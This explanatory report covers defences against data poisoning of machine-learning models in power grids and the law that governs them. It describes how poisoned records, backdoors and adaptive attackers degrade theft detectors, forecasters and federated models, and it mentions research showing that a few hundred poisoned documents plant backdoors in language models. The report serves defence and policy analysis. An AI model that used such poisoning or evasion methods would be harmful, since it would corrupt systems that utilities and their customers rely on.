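A digital signature removes that weakness. The person or device that approves the data combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. An intruder without the secret key can change the file but can't produce a valid signature for the changed version. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends signing the original data and having anyone who later changes it sign the change. If people share a key, the signature doesn't show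 which of them made the change, just as a shared login wouldn't.

An append-only log lets people add entries but not edit or delete them. One common design stores the hash of each entry in the next one. Suppose entry 500 records that an inspector changed a finding from "theft" to "no theft". If someone later edits that entry, its hash will no longer match the copy in entry 501. To hide the edit, they would have to rewrite every later entry, and a copy of the latest hash on a separate system would still expose the change. NSA advises checking the training database's certificate at every training run, and stopping the run to audit the data if the check fails.

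Access limits reduce the number of people who could corrupt the data. For example, a utility can let one person enter an inspection result and require another to approve it. That stops a single dishonest inspector, but not two who cooperate.

Signatures and logs cannot show that a reading was correct when the meter made it. If a resident bypasses the meter so that it records 0.4 kilowatt-hours instead of 1.2, the meter signs the false figure and the log keeps it permanently. If the utility's server, rather than the meter, signs readings when they arrive, a reading that someone altered on the way also gets a valid signature.

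### Physical checks and second sensors

To catch a false reading, the utility needs information from a source other than the meter. Suppose a transformer feeds 50 homes that each use 1.2 kilowatt-hours in an hour, and one home bypasses its meter so that it records only 0.4. A meter on the transformer records 60 kilowatt-hours plus wire losses, while the customers' meters add up to 59.2. The missing 0.8 is 1.3% of the total. If the utility knows the wire losses and the meters' accuracy only to within 2%, it can't distinguish one hour's gap from ordinary error. Over a month, random errors average out and a steady gap remains, although a badly calibrated transformer meter would also produce one. The gap also doesn't identify which home is responsible.

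*EnThM* (2026) looks for theft by tracking each customer's usage with simple statistics instead of a neural network. The researchers report high accuracy on benchmark data after allowing for seasonal and daily changes.

State estimation already checks control-room readings against physical laws, but an attacker who changes several meters consistently can get past it. In the three-meter example, the attacker raised the total from 100 to 130 megawatts (MW) to match a false reading on one line. If a fourth meter also measured the total and the attacker could not alter it, it would still read 100, and the software would raise an alarm.

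The extra sensor has to be independent, unlike TenneT's backup readings in 2019, which were copies of the main ones. Checks based on physical rules catch only physically impossible data, and the backdoor in *Mind the Intention* broke almost none of those rules.

Some utilities may want a machine-learning model to check their data, but an attacker can poison that model too. Agah and colleagues cite a study that used poisoned data to manipulate the algorithm that detects bad measurements.

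### Medians and trimmed means

Some bad records will get through, so the training method matters too. In the earlier example of ten 100 MW peaks, altering one record to 200 MW raised the average to 110 MW. The median stays at 100 MW, as does a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest records before averaging the rest.

The median tolerates more bad records than the trimmed mean. Suppose ten records are all 100 MW. If an attacker changes four of them to 200 MW, the median stays at 100 MW, but a trimmed mean that drops one record from each end rises to 137.5 MW. If the attacker changes five, the median rises to 150 MW. In general, no method that uses only the records can tolerate more bad records than the median, because once half of them are false, there is no way to tell from the data which half is correct. Raising all ten records by 10 MW still raises the median by 10 MW.

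Real peaks vary, which lets an attacker move the median further. Suppose the true peaks are 82, 88, 91, 95, 98, 102, 105, 109, 112 and 118 MW. The average and the median are both 100 MW. Changing the 82 to 200 raises the average to 111.8 and the median to 103.5, and changing the four lowest values to 200 raises the median to 115. The median stays within the range of the honest data, but that range is wide.

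With many records that follow a bell curve, the furthest an attacker can push the median is

$$\text{largest shift}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the honest data, ε is the share of records the attacker alters, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. Altering 10% of the records can shift the median by at most 0.25σ, and altering 30% can shift it by at most 0.84σ. If peaks have a standard deviation of 3 MW, the 10% attack can shift the median by less than 1 MW, but if the standard deviation is 20 MW, it can shift the median by up to 5 MW. The guarantee therefore protects a utility with volatile demand much less.

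Adding accurate data also helps. With 90 more accurate peaks, the one false record moves the average by only 1 MW. The NSA recommends this if only a few examples are poisoned, but it may not work against backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in both their smallest language model and their largest, which was trained on about 20 times as much clean text.

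### Training that ignores distant records

Most models have too many adjustable numbers for a simple median, so developers change how training counts errors. Ordinary training squares each error, which gives a distant record a strong pull on the result. The Huber loss limits the pull of any one record. The Cauchy loss reduces the pull as a record gets further away, so that a record at distance s has a pull of

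$$\frac{\beta^2 s}{\beta^2+s^2}$$

where β is a scale that the developer chooses. The table applies all three to the ten peaks of 100 MW with one altered to 200, using a β of 10 MW.

| Method | Pull of a record 5 MW away | Pull of a record 100 MW away | Forecast (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 5 | 100 | 110 |
| Huber | 5 | 10 | 101.1 |
| Cauchy | 4 | 1 | 100.1 |

Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh, in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested a detector on real readings taken from 200 smart meters between 2014 and 2016. In simplified form, it divides the harmonic mean of all the homes' readings, which is sensitive to small values, by their ordinary mean. If two homes each use 1.2 kilowatt-hours, the ratio is 1. If one of them reports 0.4 instead, the ratio falls to 0.75. The detector adds up recent departures from the ratio's usual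 range and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold learned from past departures.

The attacker aims to widen the thresholds so that later false readings fall within them. In one attack, the intruder alters the stored departures, which requires access to the utility's servers. In the other, between 20 and 70% of the meters send false readings for three months. Under-reporting in those months lowered the bottom threshold, as expected, but also raised the top one. The false readings lowered the level the detector expected at that time of year, so readings from the same months in the year without false readings looked abnormally high.

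Across the attack strengths tested, the Cauchy loss kept the utility's lost revenue from undetected false readings as low as any other method did, or lower. The researchers chart these losses but give no figures for them. The Cauchy loss also caused more false alarms. On clean data, the detector went 45.5 days between false alarms with the Cauchy loss and 364 days with squared errors, or about eight alarms a year instead of one. A utility with a million homes in groups of 200 would have about 40,000 false alarms a year instead of 5,000. One version of the Huber loss kept the interval at 364 days but gave less protection against poisoning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that poisoning is rare, so a utility has to decide how much extra work it will accept every year to guard against it.

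### Combining several models

Utilities can also train several models and combine their outputs. Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in *Robust Electricity Theft Detection Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Smart Grids*. They took half-hourly readings from 3,000 Irish homes, treated them all as honest, and simulated theft with six formulas. One formula reports zero for a few hours, and another reverses the order of the day's readings so that heavy use appears when electricity is cheap.

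The researchers then relabeled some customers' theft data as honest, to imitate thieves whom the utility never caught. The ordinary detectors in the study missed 6 to 20% of theft even with correct labels, so the researchers regard mislabeling of up to 20% as plausible and 30% as extreme.

The averaging ensemble averages the outputs of three neural networks. The sequential ensemble passes the data through similar networks one after another and trains them as a single model. The table shows the share of days with theft that each detector caught and the share of days without theft that it wrongly flagged.

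| Detector | Theft caught, correct labels | Theft caught, 30% poisoned | False alarms, correct labels | False alarms, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 94.1% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 18.4% |
| Averaging ensemble | 94.6% | 81.3% | 4.8% | 17.8% |
| Sequential ensemble | 95.2% | 92.2% | 2.9% | 5.8% |

The sequential ensemble's detection rate fell by about 1 percentage point when data from 10% of customers was poisoned and by 3 points at 30%. Its false alarms doubled at 30%, which is more serious. Suppose 2% of a utility's 100,000 customers steal electricity. On a given day, the ensemble trained on clean labels would catch 1,904 thieves and flag 2,842 honest customers. After the 30% poisoning, it would catch 1,844 thieves and flag 5,684 honest customers.

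Averaging the three networks gave almost no protection, probably because they all learned from the same mislabeled records and made the same mistakes. The NSA recommends ensembles because poisoned data may affect only some of the models, but that requires the models to learn from different data.

A utility could divide its customers into 50 groups, train one model on each group and let the models vote. If 40 vote "theft" and 10 vote "no theft", an attacker has to change at least 15 votes to produce a tie. One customer's false records reach only one model, so the attacker needs to control at least 15 customers in 15 different groups. This guarantee holds for any attack on the records. But each model is trained on only a fiftieth of the data. If inspectors have found 20 thefts in 1,000 visits, most of the 50 models would have no example of theft to learn from. For rarer events, a utility has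 to use fewer groups, which weakens the guarantee.

### Does a good defence work on another task?

The sequential ensemble did worse on a different grid problem. In *Robust Graph Autoencoder-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Against Data Poisoning*, Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues (2022) built detectors of false measurements for simulated grids with 14, 39 and 118 connection points. They poisoned the training data with false measurements that pass the usual bad-data check, labeling them as normal. These measurements made up as much as 30% of the training data.

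Their own detector, a graph autoencoder, represents the grid as a network of connected points. It learns to reconstruct normal measurements and raises an alarm when it reconstructs new ones badly. The table gives the share of attacks that four of the detectors caught after training on several layouts of each grid.

| Detector | 14 points, clean | 14 points, 30% poisoned | 118 points, clean | 118 points, 30% poisoned |
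|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 64.2% | 39.7% | 69.3% | 52.2% |
| Sequential ensemble | 82.8% | 69.0% | 87.9% | 78.0% |
| Graph network trained on known attacks | 89.7% | 79.5% | 96.1% | 87.2% |
| Graph autoencoder | 93.2% | 90.0% | 99.1% | 97.5% |

The sequential ensemble lost 10 to 14 points, compared with 3 points on the theft data. The results don't contradict each other, because this version learned only from supposedly normal data and the measurements were quite different. But a utility can't treat a detector's robustness on meter data as evidence that it will be robust in the control room.

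The graph autoencoder lost only 1.6 to 3.2 points. Its false alarms rose from 0.3% to 2.2% on the largest grid and from 5.0% to 8.4% on the smallest. Takiddin and colleagues credit its ability to learn how measurements at connected points relate to each other and change over time. That may explain the result, but learning by reconstruction isn't enough on its own. In water-treatment tests by Ozbek and colleagues, two autoencoders lost much of their accuracy after contamination of 10% or less. Some of the detectors compared with the graph autoencoder were also weak to begin with. The support vector machine raised false alarms on 39% of normal measurements from the smallest grid before any poisoning.

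### Judging updates from many sites

In federated learning, the coordinator can judge only the updates that sites send. It can still use the trimmed mean, dropping the most extreme values before averaging. *A Hybrid Federated Learning Framework for Enhancing Privacy and Robustness* lists this with other methods that look for anomalous participants and exclude them. One of these, multi-Krum, selects updates that lie close to many others. A method called FoolsGold instead gives less weight to sites whose updates are too similar, because an attacker who controls several sites may send much the same update from each. Both methods could penalise honest sites: FoolsGold could mark down homes in a village that all have the same heating system, and multi-Krum could exclude a steelworks because its updates are unlike the others.

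*Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances* (Alsabaan, Elsayed and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated microgrids that jointly train a model to sort disturbances, such as voltage dips and spikes, into 17 classes. Even without an attack, this model did worse than one trained on pooled data, with accuracy of 96% instead of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 0.19%. The researchers report that isolating corrupted updates greatly reduced the damage from poisoning. They assume that no more than half the sites are malicious, and every site in their experiment had the same mix of data.

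Because real sites differ, the researchers propose sorting them into groups of similar sites and applying the defence within each group. This makes an attack easier, since an attacker needs 11 of 20 sites for a majority but only three in a group of five.

*Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. It used data from 20 Australian homes with solar panels. The homes trained shared models in pairs, with one home in each pair acting as an attacker. Some attackers added random noise to their readings. Others used a neural network to find the most damaging changes, and made them either all day or only between 10:30 and 12:30, as a backdoor. The table shows how much the honest homes' solar forecast errors changed compared with a clean shared model. The backdoor column covers only the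 attacked hours.

| Defence | Random noise | Designed poisoning | Designed backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +41% | +131% | +45% |
| Groups of five homes instead of two | +19% | +35% | +14% |
| Less weight for updates that fail a trusted test | +17% | +2% | +10% |
| Each home retrains the shared model on its own data | −1% | −2% | 0% |
| All three together | +2% | +1% | +1% |

Giving less weight to updates that do badly on trusted data nearly cancelled the designed poisoning but not the random noise. This defence also failed when the homes forecast their net demand, which is consumption minus solar output. In that case, a random-noise backdoor raised the error by 22% without a defence and by 28% with this defence. An update that is wrong for two hours probably still scores fairly well on a test that covers the whole day.

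Local retraining worked in every case because the honest homes had clean records of their own. It can't help a home with a faulty meter or a new customer with no history. The retrained models also forecast consumption 11% more accurately than the clean shared model, so these homes may have gained little from sharing. Comparing the retrained models with models that each home trained alone would show how much sharing helped.

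Sievers and colleagues note that encrypting the updates protects them in transit to the coordinator but doesn't stop a compromised home from sending bad ones. Designers of theft detectors have begun to plan for compromised devices. *PrivEdge* assumes that some meters and gateways are malicious and uses robust methods to combine their updates.

Smart meters also have little computing power, so *Trustworthy distributed load forecasting* proposes a method that needs less computation, in which the sites share only one randomly chosen layer of the neural network in each round. The researchers calculate that this shrinks the attack surface by 66%. That figure describes how much less of the model is exposed, and the damage to forecasts might fall by more or less than that.

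### Testing the finished model

A trusted test set contains records that the utility has verified separately and never uses for training. Random inspections could provide one for theft detection. In the West Java example, 620 random visits would find about 25 thieves. If the old model caught 20 of them and the retrained model catches 12, something went wrong in retraining.

The test would probably miss an attack that erased theft in a single administrative area, because there is only about one thief for every four areas. It would usually miss a backdoor too.

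Engineers can look for local damage without verified labels by running the old and new models on the same customers. If the new model flags about as many customers overall but 40% fewer in district B, engineers know which new records to examine, though the cause may be harmless, such as a successful campaign against theft there. Forecasters can likewise compare the two models' errors for each district and type of customer, provided each group is large enough to measure.

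Monitoring after release catches problems that develop later. NSA suggests that slow changes in a model's performance are more likely to be drift, and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This is a weak guide for a grid because Winter Storm Elliott changed demand abruptly, a faulty software update can also cause abrupt changes, and a patient attacker would imitate slow drift. The rate of change can help engineers decide where to look first, but they still have to trace the records.

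### Undoing the damage

Engineers who suspect a model is corrupted can go back to an earlier version if the utility has kept one. But if the utility retrains monthly and discovers in September that a false feed began in March, every version since March is suspect, and the last clean one doesn't account for solar panels or data centres added over the summer.

The better remedy is to retrain without the suspect records. The provenance log should show which training sets included that feed and which models were trained on them. Without a log, engineers have to guess, and may discard six months of good data from other feeds. Removing the records can also create a new bias. For example, if they were the summer records for one district, the new model would have no summer data for that district.

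Meanwhile, the operator needs a fallback, such as a conventional forecast, fixed control rules or a planner's judgement. ERCOT's backup probably made larger errors during Winter Storm Elliott than its usual models would have, and an untested fallback may be worse than a slightly wrong model.

Some safeguards work even when nobody has noticed a problem, such as the dispatch design that converts every model output into instructions the grid can carry out. A rule that rejects a forecast of zero solar output at noon on a clear day would have caught the Australian vendor's error in 2025. Such rules limit how wrong a model's instructions can be, though they don't make the model accurate.

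### Outliers that are real

Removing outliers is the most common advice, and NSA recommends doing it before every training run. But data from a real emergency, such as Winter Storm Elliott, looks like bad data. A filter that discards the 1% of hours furthest from normal would delete 88 hours a year. These could include most of the coldest evenings, which would make the forecast least reliable when the reserve is smallest.

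Filters can also remove particular kinds of customer. Suppose 950 urban homes use an average of 10 kilowatt-hours a day, with a standard deviation of 2, and 50 rural homes with electric heating use an average of 18, with a standard deviation of 3. The average for all 1,000 homes is 10.4 and the standard deviation is 2.7. A common rule drops any home more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means any home above 18.5. It would drop about 22 of the rural homes and almost none of the urban ones. The remaining rural homes use about 16 kilowatt-hours on average, so a model trained on the filtered data would underestimate rural demand. This error would occur without any attack, and the utility would have a record that its data had passed a quality check.

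The median and the Cauchy loss have the same drawback in a milder form. They give little influence to records that differ from the majority, whether those records are false or come from unusual households. Setting a separate limit for each group would protect the rural homes in the example, but it wouldn't help a group as small as the seven Challenged households in the London benchmark, because one false record among seven has a lot of influence.

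Other evidence can distinguish genuine outliers from corrupted ones, which distance from the average alone cannot do. A genuine cold snap also appears in weather records and in neighbouring utilities' demand, whereas a forged peak probably appears in only one archive. A technician can visit a home with strange readings. A utility can therefore set outliers aside for checking and return the confirmed ones to the training data, perhaps with extra weight because they are rare. Checking takes staff time, so a utility with millions of meters could check only a sample.

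### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers usually test a defence against attacks that they design themselves, and the choice of attack can change the result. In the results above, the same weighting of updates stopped one attack on solar forecasts but not another. Anomaly detectors missed the backdoor in *Mind the Intention*, and *Integrating Data Intrusion Defense Strategy in PV Power Forecasting Framework* reports that a poisoning method compromised a solar forecasting model despite its outlier identification.

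A harder test of a defence lets the attacker study it first. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' paper, the stronger attacker examines the original detector's learning rule to choose which stored values to alter. An attacker who knew that the utility had switched to the Cauchy loss would choose differently. With β at 10 MW, a false record 100 MW away from the rest has a pull of only 1, but one 10 MW away has a pull of 5. The attacker would therefore make many small changes instead of one large one, and would need access to many more records. Signed data and access limits make that access harder to get, so they are still useful to a utility whose training method already resists a few bad records.

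## What are operators required to do, and what do they do?

The law requires few utilities to use these defences. A European Union law names data poisoning, but its rules for infrastructure start in December 2027 and cover only some systems. In the United States, mandatory cybersecurity standards protect the computers that run the high-voltage grid but mostly do not cover training data. Britain has general security rules and voluntary guidance on AI. Security agencies give the most specific advice on training data, but it is not binding.

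### Infrastructure AI under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies most of its requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that its provider, the company that develops it, intends as a "safety component" in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the phrase narrowly, to cover systems that directly protect the infrastructure against damage that could injure people or destroy property. They exclude systems that only inform staff or improve efficiency.

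The operator must also be a company that its national government has designated as critical under a separate directive, so the same product can be high-risk at a large network company but not at a small one.

| AI system | Commission's draft view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdowns | High-risk | It monitors critical functions |
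| Monitoring water pressure | High-risk | It is a safety component in the water supply |
| Forecasting electricity demand | Not high-risk | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Watching a grid's communication networks for intruders | Not high-risk | It serves only cybersecurity |
| Predicting maintenance on gas pipelines | Not high-risk | Existing safety systems work independently of it |

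Predictive maintenance is harder to classify than it appears in the table. The Commission's general list of safety functions includes detecting worn parts that could endanger people, but its gas and road examples put maintenance tools outside the category. The Commission also wants companies to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A utility could therefore argue that a model predicting transformer failures falls inside or outside the category.

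The Commission's electricity examples do not include theft detection. It protects revenue rather than equipment, so it probably does not count as high-risk, even though the best field evidence of biased data comes from theft records.

The Commission took comments on the draft guidelines until 23 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* Such guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the law, but a court can interpret it differently.

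### Does the "safety component" test leave out too much?

Volkova, Anapyanova and colleagues (2024) argued in *Being Accountable is Smart* that the test misses many of the most important grid services. An explanatory passage in the Act describes safety components as parts that protect infrastructure but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A data centre's fire alarm fits that description because the centre can run without it. AI that controls voltage or frequency does not fit, because the grid cannot run without that control. A provider could therefore claim that such a system is exempt, even though its failure would be dangerous. Volkova and colleagues proposed a separate legal act for smart grids to settle the matter.

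The Act's formal definition is wider than that passage. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can qualify through its purpose or through the consequences of its failure. A voltage controller whose malfunction endangered people would qualify by the second route, whatever its provider intended. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition in July but kept both routes.

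The amendment also narrowed the first route. The provider's stated purpose now decides whether a system has a safety function, and systems intended solely for automation or better performance have none. The Commission's draft chapter on infrastructure, written before the amendment, leaves little room for the second route because it covers a system only if it performs one of six protective functions. A company that sells a voltage controller as an "optimiser" could cite that chapter, and its customer could cite the definition, so the gap Volkova and colleagues identified is smaller but remains.

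Excluding demand forecasting is easier to defend, because reserves usually cover modest errors. The Commission's reasoning is weaker for days like those during Winter Storm Elliott.

### What the Act requires of training data

Article 10 of the Act covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Providers must record where the data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it, state their assumptions, and look for gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also account for where the system will operate, which would make it harder to justify selling a rural network a model trained on city demand.

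Article 10 also requires a search for biases that could endanger people or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Theft-detection models have this feedback loop because they direct the inspections that supply their later data. However, the requirement does not cover them, because theft detection is not a high-risk use.

The July amendment lets companies, including utilities, process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect serious biases in systems that are not high-risk, but it does not require them to look for such biases. They may use this data only when no other data would work, must strictly control access to it, and must delete it afterwards.

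Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. This includes measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data or a pre-trained component. The article sets no numerical thresholds, so a provider doesn't have to show that its model still works when 1% or 10% of its training records are poisoned. It also doesn't require any particular method of testing for backdoors.

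Technical standards are meant to supply that detail, and a company that follows an official one is legally presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Providers of infrastructure AI assess their own compliance, and no outside body checks it before sale. Breaking these rules can bring a penalty of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

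### Dates and exemptions

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and the other uses on the same list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

Systems already on the market by the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model line. If a vendor sells one unit of a grid anomaly detector in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting Articles 10 and 15. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). That deadline may matter to some municipal utilities.

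Before the delay became law, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quoted Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, who called the exemption "a loophole" and warned that it rewards companies for selling risky systems early. The problem is worse for infrastructure because utilities keep equipment for decades. The Digital Omnibus explains the exemption without mentioning retraining, so it is unclear whether the design of a detector retrained every month on new data still counts as unchanged.

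Other EU laws apply to operators whether or not they use AI. One example is the European Commission's *network code on sector-specific rules for cybersecurity aspects of cross-border electricity flows* (2024). Such rules protect the systems that hold training data but do not cover what the data contain.

### Mandatory standards in the United States

The binding American rules are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. NERC writes them and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and a violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. They apply to the bulk electric system, roughly the power stations and lines connected at 100 kilovolts or more. That system excludes local networks, customers' meters, and the inspection records that utilities use to detect theft.

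Within the bulk system, the standards protect computers whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A control-room server meets that test, but a server that trains next month's forecasting model usually doesn't, because altered records would cause harm only when operators use the model, perhaps weeks later. The American test is stricter than the Commission's draft in one respect, since a company can't exclude a computer on the grounds that it has a backup.

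Some CIP standards protect data indirectly. One covers information that would help an attacker break into a protected system, which seldom includes load history. Another protects live measurements from tampering as they travel between control centres, but not after they reach an archive. If the archive is inside the protected network, rules on access and logging apply to the server. A third standard requires operators to manage vendor risks when they buy the most important protected systems. NERC operating standards also require procedures for checking the quality of live data. None of these standards sets requirements for the records used to train a model, so an operator could comply fully and still train an intrusion detector on archived data that includes an attack.

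Federal work specific to AI is advisory. NERC has a white paper on AI in real-time operations. NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023 and a draft cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025. A 2024 Department of Energy report on AI in energy infrastructure distinguishes among unintended failures, attacks on AI, hostile uses of AI, and compromised software suppliers.

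Some states have gone a little further. Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure, and New York's order makes utilities report on their AI twice a year. Neither sets a test for training data. Water utilities serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to their computer systems, every five years, but they have no equivalent of the CIP standards.

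### Britain

Regulations from 2018 require large British energy companies to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to secure their networks and information systems, with fines of up to £17 million. Ofgem and the government enforce the regulations jointly. The wording is broad enough to cover an archive of training data, but each company decides which measures that archive needs.

Ofgem's May 2025 guidance on the ethical use of AI covers governance, risk management and staff skills. Its aim is AI that is safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable, but it adds no new legal duties. Existing duties may matter more to customers, because suppliers' licences require them to treat households fairly, including when they use a model to choose which homes to inspect for theft.

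### Two sets of advice from security agencies

In May 2025, six agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published guidance on AI data security that covers three risks. The first is the data supply chain, since records from outside may arrive wrong or someone may alter them after arrival. The second is poisoning, or malicious modification of data, and the third is drift.

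Besides signatures and logs, the NSA and its partners recommend checking data before they enter the database and retesting a model each time it receives new data. A utility that retrains monthly would have to test each model twelve times a year to follow this advice, and a scheduled job that retrains overnight with nobody watching would not follow it.

They also suggest that buyers require data and model suppliers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. This gives a utility something to enforce, but its value is limited because a supplier that has never looked for a backdoor can honestly sign.

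The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners deals with operational technology and has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how developers should build it securely.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task at all, and manage the data and the vendors involved.
3. Set up governance, testing and assurance.
4. Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

Unlike the May guidance, it warns that the central store of consistent sensor data that good models need would also show an intruder how the plant works. The agencies prefer designs that send selected data out of the control network rather than designs that let an AI system reach in. They want vendor contracts to include the terms described earlier. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions, and they keep people responsible for safety.

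Neither document is binding, but an operator can bind a vendor to parts of the advice by writing them into a contract. The European Commission notes that a utility can do the same with the AI Act's requirements, even for a system that the Act doesn't class as high-risk.

### What utilities report doing

Surveys of AI in utilities mostly count how many companies use it, and few cover how they look after the data. The figures in circulation on that subject come from a report by Kiteworks, a company that sells data security software. Perfettibile, a manager there, writes in the trade magazine Electrical Review that 14% of energy organisations have an incident playbook for AI and 27% encrypt their training data (*If AI is compromised, what fails next in critical energy operations?*).

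Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk*, published in December 2025, surveyed 225 security, IT and risk leaders in ten industries and eight regions. Perfettibile's article does not give the number from energy companies, but it was probably 22. The eight different percentages he cites for the sector (9, 14, 18, 27, 36, 41, 45 and 50) all match whole numbers of people out of 22 when rounded, and no smaller sample would produce all eight. An even split of 225 people among ten industries would also give about 22.

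The 14% therefore probably represents three people and the 27% six. With so few respondents, the true share of energy organisations with an AI playbook could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. Perfettibile compares the 14% with an all-industry average 13 points higher. If energy companies matched that average, a sample of 22 would still include three or fewer with a playbook about 12% of the time. The survey is weak evidence that energy lags behind other industries, but it does suggest that most energy companies lack a playbook.

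| Practice | Energy | All industries | Probable number out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on access to data sets | 50% | 35% | 11 |
| Isolated environments for training | 36% | 26% | 8 |
| Encryption of training data | 27% | 39% | 6 |
| Incident playbook for AI | 14% | 27% | 3 |

The survey also found that 18% of the energy respondents, or about four people, could trace where their training data came from, and 9%, or two, tested their AI with simulated attacks. Tracing is more useful against poisoning than encryption, which keeps outsiders from reading the archive but doesn't stop false measurements that arrive through the normal channel or an employee who changes a label.

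Kiteworks concludes that energy companies are good at protecting individual systems and poor at monitoring them together. This is plausible and agrees with EPRI's 2020 finding that utilities tracked access to their meter data better than they tracked the models using that data. But Kiteworks sells central control over data, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. A regulator could get better figures by asking every utility the same questions, as New York's twice-yearly reports would allow.

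### How the duties compare with the failures

The table sets some of the failures described earlier against the two sets of binding rules.

| Failure | EU AI Act | US mandatory grid standards |
|---|---|---|
| A utility labels customers it never inspected as honest | Probably no duty, because theft detection protects revenue | No duty, because meters and local networks are outside the standards |
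| False records enter a demand forecaster's history | No duty under the Commission's draft | Usually no duty, because the harm takes longer than 15 minutes |
| Attack records enter the "normal" data of a grid anomaly detector | Articles 10 and 15, for new designs at designated operators, from December 2027 | Controls on access and software changes if the detector is part of a protected system, but no check of the records |
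| A conventional controller acts on frozen readings, as in Germany in 2019 | No duty, because the controller was not AI | Procedures for checking the quality of live data |

Only the EU imposes a duty aimed directly at poisoned training data, and it applies only to the uses in the third row of the table. Most research on poisoned grid models concerns uses in the first two rows. Extending the high-risk category to every forecaster and theft detector would be too broad, since a forecaster that only helps a retailer buy electricity can do little physical harm. A narrower rule could cover any model whose output automatically changes a power station's schedule or sends a technician to a customer.

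### Cost, old equipment and unclear responsibility

Operators object that such duties cost more than they are worth. EU lawmakers accepted part of this argument when they delayed the high-risk rules, citing a compliance burden "heavier than expected". The cost depends on the measure. If a utility had 2 million meters that couldn't sign their readings, replacing them all at $150 each would cost $300 million. Signing the readings as they reach the server would cost far less but give weaker protection. Keeping a log of who edited inspection results is cheaper still.

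A related objection is that money should go to basic security first. The intruders in Poland used factory passwords, and nobody has publicly confirmed a poisoning attack on infrastructure. This is a good reason to change the passwords before buying a poisoning detector, but operators should still secure access to the archive, because the same basic controls protect it too.

Old equipment is a harder obstacle. CISA and its partners acknowledge that high-quality, consistent sensor data are difficult to collect from scattered sites, and that devices may use incompatible protocols and formats. If a sensor sends only a number, the operator cannot record the reading's provenance, but can still record when it arrived, from which address, and what software did to it afterwards.

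Responsibility is unclear mainly because vendors and utilities each control part of the data. Under the AI Act, the provider must meet Articles 10 and 15. The utility, as the "deployer", must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. In the earlier example, where a false feed began in March and was discovered in September, logs kept for only six months would barely go back to the start of the problem.

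Suppose a vendor sells a utility a new grid anomaly detector in 2028, and the utility retrains it every month on its own archive. In July, an employee marks the hours of an intrusion as normal operation. In September, the detector misses a second intrusion. If the vendor planned for monthly retraining and included it in its original assessment, the vendor remains the provider, even though it never saw the July records. If the utility retrained the detector in a way the vendor had not foreseen, the utility may have become the provider, with all the duties of Article 10. Each company therefore has a reason to describe the retraining in a way that makes the other the provider.

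The vendor may not know that the Act applies, because a utility doesn't have to disclose that its government has designated it as critical. The rules are simpler in the United States, where NERC can penalise the utility but not the software vendor, so the utility can recover its losses from the vendor only if their contract allows it.

Volkova and colleagues propose identifying the risks and the responsible party at each stage, from planning and data collection through training to operation. For the detector, the contract would state who approves each month's training data, who tests the retrained model, and who can order a return to the previous version, so neither company would have to wait for a court to decide which of them was the provider.
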